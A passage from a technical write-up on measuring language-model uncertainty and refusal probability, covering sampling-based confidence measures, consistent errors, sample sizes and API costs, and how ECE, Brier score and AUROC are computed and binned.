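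Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy more widely, on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They drew ten replies at a temperature of 1, with a prompt that asked for one brief sentence and didn't mention declining to answer. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping replies by meaning, so much of the benefit came from ignoring differences in wording. A version of self-verification scored 0.698.

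All these measures assume that correct answers resemble one another more than wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, using eight datasets that covered question answering, summarization and database query writing. They drew 30 replies to each item, at six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and measured how many words each pair of replies shared. On every dataset, correct replies were on average more similar to the other replies than wrong ones were.

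The pattern was less dependable for individual questions. On Natural Questions, Xiao and colleagues had to pool five or six questions at a time before the difference was statistically significant in 60% of the groups. The pattern was also weaker on two of three database tasks for a model with extra training on such tasks. The researchers suggest this training makes wrong answers less varied. But the comparison involved two different base models, so the training may not be the only cause.

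### Sampled accuracy as a training target

An evaluator with an answer key can also use repeated samples to estimate how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and calculated the share that were correct. They called this share the "ground truth" for P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, and trained models to predict it from the question alone. If 20 of the 30 answers were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know".

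This sampled accuracy is the only measure here that separates the two questions the model answers the same way every time. It is 1 when the repeated answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Calculating it requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't be used to warn a user about a new question, but it is a useful target for training and testing estimates that can be.

Refusals lower sampled accuracy because they count as incorrect. Sampled accuracy equals P(Answering) multiplied by the accuracy of the answers, which for the award question is 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. A model that declines half the time but is always correct when it answers would also score 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues largely avoided this problem by putting ten worked examples in the prompt, so their models almost always gave an answer in the right format. To measure the knowledge of a model that often declines, an evaluator would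 need to force it to answer.

For questions with one correct answer, sampled accuracy equals agreement when the most frequent answer is right. When that answer is wrong, sampled accuracy is at most 1 minus the agreement. So if agreement is 0.9, the model is right on either 90% of samples or at most 10%, and you can't tell which from the samples alone.

Sampled accuracy also differs from the accuracy of the most frequent answer. If a model gives the right answer on 12 of 30 samples and spreads the other 18 over many wrong answers, its sampled accuracy is 0.4, but a system that returns the most frequent answer would be right. The better target depends on whether users will see a single sampled reply or the most frequent answer.

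High sampled accuracy doesn't always indicate knowledge either. Kadavath and colleagues cite an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. About three quarters of these numbers are composite, so a model that picked at random would appear to have a 75% chance of knowing the answer. Its agreement would be close to zero, because it would name a different number nearly every time. Short questions with a single answer, like those in SimpleQA, mostly avoid this problem.

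### Answers that are consistently wrong

The main objection to using agreement as a measure of confidence is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer. A consistently wrong answer produces the same counts as a consistently right one, so no formula that uses only the counts can tell them apart, and drawing more samples doesn't help. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that methods for detecting false answers "detect consistency, not correctness".

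Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for the narrower purpose of catching confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary randomly from sample to sample. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein on one try and the wrong variant on the next. They state that the method doesn't help with errors a model has learned from its training data, such as common misconceptions. This limitation matters more when more of a model's errors are consistent across samples.

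Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, showed that a model can be consistently wrong even about something it knows. They started with questions that a model answered correctly all six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They then put a short passage before each question. In one version a child asks for help with a school project, and in another two students prepare for a test. With these passages added, some answers became wrong, and the researchers measured how certain the models were of the wrong answers.

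For each measure of certainty, including semantic entropy, Simhi and colleagues chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. The two passages tended to produce these confident errors on the same questions, so the errors were more than noise. For semantic entropy, the overlap between the two sets of confident errors was 7% to 27%, depending on the model and questions, compared with 3% to 11% for random sets of errors of the same size. When the researchers tried to filter out the confident errors, a measure based on the diversity of samples missed more of them than two measures based on token probabilities.

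The range of 10% to 40% doesn't show how common confident errors are in ordinary use. The researchers selected questions whose answers the models knew and used passages they expected to cause mistakes, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters. They also excluded errors caused by false beliefs or missing knowledge, which may be more common.

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the frequency with a test that used ordinary prompts. It gave 130 school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions about format to two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models, and drew five replies to each prompt from each model at a temperature of 0.7. The five replies agreed completely in 421 of the 520 combinations of model and prompt, and the shared answer was wrong in 40 of those, or 9.5%. In the 99 combinations with any disagreement,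 the most frequent answer was wrong 61 times, or 61.6%. Disagreement was therefore a strong warning sign, but about 40% of all the errors occurred when all five replies agreed.

The study probably overstates how well disagreement works for factual questions. For prompts with formatting instructions, Arana and colleagues recorded only whether each reply obeyed the instruction, so their measure of disagreement already included a check for correctness. Its AUROC was 0.963 on those prompts, but 0.680 on mathematics and 0.656 on multiple-choice questions.

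In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama 3 model gave the same wrong answer in all ten replies for about 12% of its errors on a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Ten replies are less likely than five to all agree, so the lower figure doesn't mean that this model is safer.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that consistent errors stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow, and that all four detection methods tested had clear trouble detecting them. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) found a similar pattern on TriviaQA, where the best measure of agreement had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama 3 8B but only about 0.65 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, agreement instead worked better for the two stronger models (0.77 and 0.79) than for Llama (0.67).

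A model can repeat the same wrong answer without having learned a misconception. Chauhan noticed that models sometimes answer questions about obscure people with the most common answer to that type of question. A model asked for an unknown person's occupation may reply "politician" every time, and the agreement makes a guess look like knowledge.

Questions that have no answer are harder still. Chauhan asked the same three models 500 such questions, and they made up an answer 88% to 93% of the time. The best measure of agreement had an AUROC of 0.59 for Llama and 0.50, no better than chance, for the other two. P(Answering) would probably have done little better with the same prompts, because the models rarely declined. Chauhan recommends detecting such questions and declining them before computing any confidence score.

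Training can make consistent errors more or less common. Yu and colleagues point out that a reward for correctness alone treats all wrong answers alike, so a model may learn to repeat a single wrong answer. In their experiments, training with this reward changed the average ECE of semantic confidence only slightly; it rose for two models and fell for a third. They then added a reward for right answers that agree with the model's other answers and for wrong answers that disagree with them. Average ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.11 for a Llama model, from 0.26 to 0.11 for a Qwen model and from 0.20 to 0.13 for a Mistral model. The added reward makes agreement more informative, but using it requires retraining the model.

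A second model can also judge the answer, since it may not make the same mistakes as the first. On TriviaQA, Chauhan found that the best judge raised the AUROC for Llama from 0.81 to 0.84. For GPT-4o, the best judge scored 0.65, the same as agreement among the samples.

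## How many samples are needed and what they cost

An estimate of P(Answering) comes from a limited number of replies, so it will differ by chance from the model's true probability of answering. Sampling more replies reduces this error slowly, and each reply costs money.

### Error on a single question

Let p be the true probability that the model answers a question, and code each reply as 1 if it answers and 0 if it declines. A single reply then has a mean of p and a variance of p(1−p). Replies drawn in fresh conversations are independent, so the variance of their average is p(1−p)/S, where S is the number of samples. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

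$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{S}}$$

| True P(Answering) | S = 5 | S = 10 | S = 30 | S = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Ten samples are enough to separate a question the model nearly always answers from one it nearly always declines, but they give very rough estimates for questions in between. If the model answers half the time, ten samples will give an estimate below 0.3 or above 0.7 about one time in nine.

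Ranking questions correctly can also take many samples. Suppose the true values for two questions are 0.6 and 0.7. With ten samples per question, the estimates will be in the right order about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. With 100 samples per question, this rises to about 93%.

### When nearly all the replies agree

The formula requires the true p, which the evaluator doesn't know, so people usually substitute the estimate. This works well in the middle of the range but badly near 0 or 1. If all 100 replies are answers, the estimate is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a model that declines a question 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of answering it 100 times in a row.

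The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every value of p that lies close enough to the observed share, with the standard error calculated from that p instead of from the estimate. For an observed share $\hat p$, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2S} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{S}+\frac{z^2}{4S^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{S}}$$

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table compares it with the simpler interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. The first row is the award question from the beginning, and the last three are the imaginary questions used to illustrate the calculation of P(Answering).

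| Answers | Estimate | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.42 to 0.98 | 0.40 to 0.89 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| 62 of 100 | 0.62 | 0.52 to 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.71 |
| 3 of 100 | 0.03 | −0.00 to 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.08 |

When a question produces no refusals, we can calculate an upper limit on its refusal rate directly. If the true refusal rate is r, the chance of seeing no refusals in 100 samples is $(1-r)^{100}$. This equals 5% when r is 0.0295, so 100 answers in a row are still compatible with a true refusal rate of about 3%. For S samples, the limit is approximately 3/S, which gives 10% for 30 samples. The Wilson interval's upper limit is slightly higher, at 3.7% for 100 samples, because the interval leaves only 2.5% of the probability on each side.

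### More samples or more questions

The error on a test average behaves differently from the error on one question. Let V be the variance of the true P(Answering) across questions, and W the average of p(1−p) within questions. If the N questions in the test are a random sample of all the questions an evaluator cares about, the standard error of the average P(Answering) is

$$SE_{\text{average}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(V + \frac{W}{S}\right)}$$

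More questions shrink both terms, while more samples per question shrink only the second. For an illustration, take a model with an average P(Answering) of 0.5, a V of 0.15 and a W of 0.10:

| Questions | Samples per question | Total replies | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.013 |
| 4,326 | 1 | 4,326 | 0.008 |
| 4,326 | 100 | 432,600 | 0.006 |

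Sampling one reply to each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions gives a far more precise average than sampling 100 replies to each of 100 questions, and costs less than half as much. Increasing from one reply per question to 100 on the full set multiplies the cost by 100 but reduces the standard error by less than a quarter. Treating all 432,600 replies as independent would give a standard error below 0.001, which is nearly eight times too small, because replies to the same question mostly repeat the same information.

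If the evaluator cares only about these 4,326 questions, V drops out of the calculation, and taking 100 samples per question cuts the standard error from 0.005 to 0.0005. But people usually treat a benchmark score as evidence about other factual questions too.

Scores that relate refusals to errors can require more questions than simple rates do. Pan and colleagues computed their Refusal Index on random subsets of the data containing 50 to 2,000 questions, with 50 subsets of each size. They needed about 25% more questions to bring the index's standard deviation down to a tenth of its mean than to do the same for accuracy on attempted questions.

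Extra questions can't replace extra samples when the evaluator wants a separate estimate for each question. With one sample, every estimate is 0 or 1. Even with ten, the sampling error is large enough to distort ECE and the Brier score.

### How often one refusal verdict changes

Safety testing provides some direct evidence on how many samples are needed to measure refusals. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model replied to each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A language model labeled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

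Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, five replies at a temperature of 0 gave mixed labels on 5.1% of prompts, compared with 23.6% at a temperature of 1.

These percentages depend on how many samples an evaluator draws. If a model departs from its usual behavior on 5% of tries, the evaluator has a 23% chance of seeing this at least once in five samples and a 64% chance in twenty. A test with more seeds would therefore have found more unstable prompts in the same models.

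Larsen also compared small numbers of replies from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority label of a larger set:

| Replies used | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 | All temperatures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 10 | – | – | – | 97.8% |

The larger set contains five replies at each fixed temperature and all 20 replies in the pooled column. At a temperature of 1, a single reply matched the majority of the five replies 90.3% of the time.

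That figure overstates the reliability of single samples, because each sample is itself one of the five replies that determine the majority. Suppose a model refuses a prompt half the time and complies the other half. A reply chosen at random from five will match their majority 69% of the time, but a new reply would match it only 50% of the time.

Matching a majority label is also easier than estimating a probability, because a prompt the model refuses 60% of the time has the same majority label as one it refuses 95% of the time. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. This is sensible for finding the majority label but not for estimating P(Answering).

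Some of the instability came from the labels. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts at a temperature of 0, but the labeling model gave mixed labels to the replies for nine of those prompts. Drawing more replies averages out random labeling errors, but it doesn't correct a systematic tendency to mistake refusals for answers.

The prompts were requests for harmful or copyrighted material, so the refusals reflect safety training rather than missing knowledge, and the percentages don't apply to factual questions. But instability is probably uneven across factual questions too. In the Llama part of the study, 68% of prompts kept the same label across all 20 replies, while 89% of the copyright-related prompts fell below 80% agreement. Using a fixed number of samples per prompt would waste many replies on the stable prompts.

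### The price of 100 samples

Sampling 100 replies to each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions means generating and grading 432,600 replies. One ordinary pass takes 4,326 replies, and computing the Refusal Index takes at most twice that.

The price depends mainly on the length of the replies. Suppose the prompt, with its ten worked examples and the question, is 500 tokens long. A model that replies immediately might write 20 tokens, while one that reasons first might write 2,000, about half of Pan and colleagues' limit. Providers charge for reasoning tokens as output.

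Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A later list from OpenAI adds two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. At those prices, SimpleQA would cost:

| Model | Short reply, 1 sample | Short reply, 100 samples | Long reasoning, 1 sample | Long reasoning, 100 samples |
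|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.26 | $26 | $4.54 | $454 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $5.19 | $519 | $91 | $9,085 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $21 | $2,076 | $363 | $36,338 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $26 | $2,596 | $454 | $45,423 |

The short-reply figures are a lower limit for models that always reason. Fable 5.2 always reasons, and OpenAI lists no effort level below "low" for GPT-6 Astra. The real cost could fall anywhere between the two cases, or above both if the model reasons at length about obscure facts. An evaluator can estimate it by running 50 questions once and multiplying the cost to match the full number of questions and samples.

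The cost of grading is negligible next to that of a large reasoning model, though it is more than the cost of generating the short replies with Luna. If the grading instructions, question and reply come to 500 tokens, grading all 432,600 replies with GPT-4o-mini, the grader that Pan and colleagues used, would cost about $33. Searching for a prescribed refusal string first reduces the grading cost. If 70% of replies are refusals in the prescribed form, only the other 30% need grading, at a cost of about $10.

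### Caching, batches and stopping early

Prompt caching saves money because all 100 requests for a question contain the same text. The provider stores the processed text and charges less to reuse it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens to store the text the first time and $1 per million to read it again, compared with $10 per million for uncached input. Cached input for Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, one fortieth of the normal input price.

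Caching each question's full prompt once and reading it from the cache 99 times would cut GPT-6 Astra's input cost on SimpleQA from $2,163 to about $241. The total cost would fall by 74% for short replies, from $2,596 to $674, but by only 4% for long reasoning, where output accounts for nearly all of the cost. Providers may set a minimum length for cached prompts, which a 500-token prompt might not reach.

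Batch processing lowers the cost in both cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists batch requests at half the standard rates, but replies are not immediate. This would reduce the long-reasoning total from $45,423 to about $22,700. Batch rates for cached input are also halved, so the two discounts can combine, although an evaluator has less control over whether a batched request uses the cache.

A third way to save money is to stop sampling early on questions that look clear. For example, an evaluator could draw ten replies to every question and draw another 90 only if the ten include both answers and refusals. If the first ten replies were all answers or all refusals for 60% of SimpleQA's questions, the total would be 43,260 + 0.4 × 4,326 × 90 = 198,996 replies, or 46% of the full 432,600. The evaluator could still send the requests in two batches. If GPT-6 Astra reasoned at equal length on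 every question, the run would cost about $10,400. But the model may well reason longest on the questions that need more samples, so this method could save a smaller share of tokens than of replies.

However, stopping early biases estimates toward 0 and 1, which makes the model look more consistent than it is. If a model answers a question 90% of the time, it has a 35% chance of answering ten times in a row, in which case the evaluator stops and records 1.00. Averaged over many repetitions of the procedure, the estimate is 0.93 instead of 0.90. Requiring 20 identical replies before stopping would reduce the chance of such a run to 12%.

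An evaluator who only wants to know whether the model usually answers or usually declines needs far fewer samples. One rule is to stop as soon as one kind of reply leads the other by three. For a question that the model answers 80% of the time, this takes about five samples on average and gives the right verdict 98% of the time. For a question that it answers exactly 50% of the time, the rule takes nine samples on average, and either verdict is equally likely. The rule is useful for sorting questions, but the share of answers when sampling stops is a poor estimate of P(Answering).

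### Two samples and a stated confidence

Another approach is to get more information from each sample. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested this with three open reasoning models on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities. They drew ten replies per question, each with an answer and a stated confidence, then repeatedly chose smaller sets from the ten to see how well fewer samples would have done.

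They compared answer agreement, stated confidence (averaged over the replies that gave the most frequent answer) and a combination, which was simply the mean of the two numbers. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the most frequent answer was correct:

| Estimate | Samples | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
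| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Combination | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combination | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In all three areas, the combined estimate with two samples performed better than either estimate alone with eight. Increasing the number of samples from two to eight raised the combined estimate's AUROC by 0.042 in mathematics and by about 0.02 in the other two areas. The exact weights made little difference as long as both estimates contributed.

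The result is an average, and on 3 of the 17 tasks, one of the single estimates with eight samples did slightly better than the combination with two. In law, for instance, agreement among eight samples scored 0.668 and the combination 0.654. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice, unlike SimpleQA.

Agreement from two samples is either 0.5 or 1, so it leaves most questions tied. A stated confidence can separate the tied questions, which probably explains part of the gain. P(Answering) has a similar weakness with two samples, because it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. But Del and colleagues measured agreement, not refusal frequency, and a refusal may not include a stated confidence in any answer. Their study therefore doesn't show whether two samples would be enough if a refusal count replaced agreement. An evaluator could test this cheaply on a few hundred questions by asking for a stated confidence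 with both answers and refusals, then comparing the combination of confidence and refusal count from two samples with P(Answering) from 100 samples.

### Estimators that generate less text

Some recent methods try to avoid repeated sampling altogether. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, propose one that reads only the beginning of a single reply. Their method, Logit Magnitude, works as follows:

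1. After each new token, take the largest logits and combine the positive ones into a score.
2. Keep a list of the highest scores so far, typically the top five or ten.
3. Stop generating when no new score has entered the list for a set number of tokens, or when the reply ends.
4. Average the scores on the list.

With the small model Qwen3.5-4B on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, this gave an AUROC of 0.791 after 16.3 tokens on average. Reading the full replies took 19.4 tokens and gave 0.793. Semantic entropy took 196 tokens, so most of the saving came from using one reply instead of several. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, Logit Magnitude scored 0.750 and semantic entropy scored 0.761.

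Logit Magnitude can't estimate a refusal probability as it stands, because its score has no natural scale and a reply that confidently declines could score much like one that confidently answers. Stopping each reply early could still reduce the compute needed for P(Answering) if the start of the reply shows whether the model will answer. A reasoning model answers or refuses only after its reasoning, which takes most of the compute, so stopping early would save little.

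A second method from the same study, MetaUE, scores new questions without generating any replies. Zhu and colleagues compute Logit Magnitude for a set of training prompts. An existing text encoder then converts each prompt into a list of numbers, and a small network learns to predict the prompt's Logit Magnitude from those numbers. On NewsQA, MetaUE reached an AUROC of 0.717 with Qwen3.5-4B. An evaluator could train the same kind of network to predict P(Answering), but would need repeated samples for the training questions. Taking 100 samples for each of 1,000 questions would mean generating 100,000 replies. The network's predictions might also fail on new topics or after a change in the prompt.

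A method based on beam search is easier to adapt. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) note that ordinary sampling wastes effort on short answers. When they drew ten replies to trivia questions, 30% to 50% of the shortest replies duplicated earlier ones. Their alternative takes four steps:

1. Extend several partial replies at once, keeping only the ten most likely at each step, until there are ten different complete replies.
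2. Calculate the probability of each complete reply.
3. Divide these by their total, so that the ten weights sum to 1.
4. Measure how much each reply differs in meaning from the answer under test, and average the differences using the weights.

Fadeeva and colleagues prove that this estimate has a smaller expected squared error than one from ten random samples whenever the ten replies hold more than 84% of the total probability. This condition held for 22.7% of the trivia questions they examined. It is sufficient but not necessary, and in their experiments beam search usually did better even across all the questions.

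To estimate a refusal probability, an evaluator would replace the last step with labeling each reply as an answer or a refusal. The proof still applies because it works for any quantity between 0 and 1. The replies' probabilities also set firm limits, since the true refusal probability is at least the total probability of the refusals and at most 1 minus the total probability of the answers. If refusals among the ten replies account for 25% of the probability and answers account for 65%, the true value lies between 25% and 35%, with no sampling error.

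When the prompt prescribes a refusal string and the model replies without reasoning, the evaluator can give the model the prompt followed by that string and multiply the probabilities of the string's tokens. This takes even less compute because it needs only one pass and no sampling, but it misses refusals in other words. Both this method and beam search need token probabilities, so they may not work with commercial models.

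Neither shortcut works well when the model reasons before answering, because ten reasoning texts cover almost none of the possible ones. An evaluator could sample the reasoning and calculate the exact refusal probability after each text, but this may only slightly reduce the number of samples needed. In the earlier example, where the model nearly always declines unless a plausible name appears in its reasoning, exact probabilities from 92 reasoning texts would be as accurate as 100 ordinary samples, because nearly all the variation comes from whether the name appears.

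## Scoring the estimates with ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all require a confidence estimate for each question and a label marking the answer right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most benchmarks already supply both. Yet none of the nine recent model reports they reviewed, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave a calibration score.

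Because a refusal contains no answer to grade, it is easiest to start with forced answers.

### Ten questions scored by hand

Suppose an evaluator draws ten replies to each of ten questions to estimate P(Answering), then asks each question once more, forbids refusals and grades the answer:

| Question | P(Answering) | Forced answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | Right | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.0 | Right | 0.00 |
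| 3 | 1.0 | Wrong | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.9 | Right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Right | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.7 | Wrong | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.6 | Right | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.4 | Wrong | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.3 | Wrong | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.1 | Wrong | 0.01 |

To compute ECE, the evaluator sorts the questions into bins and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the questions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

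Here $n_b$ is the number of questions in bin $b$. With five bins of equal width, and values on an edge going into the lower bin, the calculation is:

| P(Answering) | Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.01 |
| Above 0.2, to 0.4 | 2 | 0.350 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.07 |
| Above 0.4, to 0.6 | 1 | 0.600 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.04 |
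| Above 0.6, to 0.8 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.05 |
| Above 0.8, to 1.0 | 4 | 0.975 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.09 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.26.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

The squared errors add up to 1.96, so the Brier score is 0.196. More than half of the total comes from question 3, where the model never declined and was wrong.

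AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher estimate, with ties counting one half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. Questions 1 and 2 each have a higher estimate than four of the wrong answers and tie with question 3, for 4.5 points each. Questions 4 and 5 get four points each, and question 7 gets three. The total is 20, so AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80.

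Suppose the evaluator replaces these estimates with a confidence of 0.5, the overall accuracy, for every question. ECE falls to 0, although the new estimates don't distinguish between questions. AUROC falls to 0.5, and the Brier score rises from 0.196 to 0.25. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn of this weakness in ECE and note that the Brier score avoids it because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities minimize it on average. If the true probability of a right answer is $q$, the expected squared error of an estimate $\hat p$ is $(\hat p - q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $\hat p = q$.

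### Splitting the Brier score

A low Brier score can come from good calibration, good discrimination or a test on which nearly all the answers have the same outcome. In 1973 the meteorologist A. H. Murphy published a formula that separates these. Group the questions by their estimate, and let $c_k$ be the estimate shared by group $k$, $a_k$ the group's accuracy, and $\bar a$ the accuracy on the whole test:

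$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \; - \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term is like ECE with squared gaps, and lower is better. Resolution is higher when accuracy differs more between groups, and it is subtracted because higher is better. Base uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right.

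The two weather forecasters from the background section, in whose town it rains on 30% of days, illustrate the terms:

| Forecaster | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% before wet days, 80% before dry ones | 0.59 | 0.451 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.451 | 1.0 |

The forecaster who always announces 30% gets the better Brier score. But her colleague's resolution of 0.21 cancels all of the base uncertainty, so his entire score comes from poor calibration.

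For the ten questions, the calibration term is 0.129, resolution is 0.183 and base uncertainty is 0.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.129 − 0.183 + 0.25 = 0.196. The calibration and resolution terms are unreliable because seven of the eight different estimates occur only once, and a group of one has an accuracy of either 0 or 1. A useful split needs many questions per group. Merging nearby estimates into bins makes the groups larger, but the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

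Base uncertainty varies with accuracy, so Brier scores from different tests, or from models with different accuracy, aren't directly comparable. A model that is right 5% of the time can score 0.0475 by giving every question a confidence of 0.05.

### How the bins change ECE

ECE has no single value for a given set of estimates. The ten questions produce all of these:

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| One bin | 0.18 |
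| Five of equal width, edge values in the upper bin | 0.18 |
| Five of equal width, edge values in the lower bin | 0.26 |
| Ten of equal width, edge values in the upper bin | 0.30 |
| Ten of equal width, edge values in the lower bin | 0.32 |
| Five with two questions each | 0.18 or 0.20 |

Splitting a bin never lowers ECE, and it raises ECE if one half is overconfident and the other underconfident, because the two gaps no longer cancel. In the last row, the result depends on which two of the three questions with an estimate of 1.0 share a bin.

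The rule for assigning values that fall on a bin edge matters a lot for P(Answering), but many evaluations don't state it. With ten samples and ten bins of equal width, every possible estimate lies on an edge. A simple remedy is to give each of the eleven possible values its own bin. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a study of the confidence that models state, used bins that would do this. It sorted values below 1 into ten bins of equal width and put a confidence of exactly 1 in an eleventh. A separate bin for 1 would help with P(Answering) even with 100 samples, because models never decline many of the questions, which makes those estimates exactly 1.

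When confidence scores cluster on a few values, they also leave other bins nearly empty. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. For each model, the three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of responses. Dai and Wang warn that the sparse bins make ECE unreliable.

Small bins also add sampling error. If a perfectly calibrated bin with a confidence of 0.7 holds ten questions, its accuracy will differ from 0.7 by about 0.11 on average. With 100 questions, the average difference is about 0.04. ECE counts these chance gaps as miscalibration, so its value tends to be too high, and adding bins makes this worse.

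The choice of bins doesn't always change how methods rank by ECE. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports ECE for confidence scores from a model called Laya, before and after two kinds of recalibration. The original scores had an ECE of 0.133 with five bins and 0.156 with twenty. Both recalibrations lowered ECE under all five binning rules tested, and the same one was always better. But twenty bins raised the better method's ECE from 0.065 to 0.090, an increase of more than a third, so comparing ECE values from different studies is risky unless the bins match. Bins can differ even within one study. Wei and colleagues used 30 bins of equal size to plot answer agreement on SimpleQA, but 15 bins of equal width to plot stated confidence.

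Whatever the bins, ECE can't be lower than its value with a single bin:

$$\text{ECE} \ge \big|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\big|$$

This bound is useful because it needs only two averages. Michael and colleagues found that their models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time, so the ECE of the pooled answers is at least 0.09. The ECE can be well above the bound. In one of their tests, models estimated a person's age at death and the chance that the estimate was close enough. OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of 54.1% and a score of 54.2%, which puts the bound at 0.001, but its ECE was 0.029.

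### What counts as correct

In practice, an evaluator may have only ordinary replies, some of which are refusals. Suppose that in an ordinary run the model declined questions 7 to 10 and gave the same answers as before to the other six. The evaluator could label the refusals wrong, drop them, or go back and force answers. With the same five bins as in the first calculation, the scores are:

| Treatment of refusals | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
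|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by forced answers | 0.26 | 0.196 | 0.80 |
| Labeled wrong | 0.28 | 0.216 | 0.875 |
| Dropped | 0.23 | 0.257 | 0.625 |

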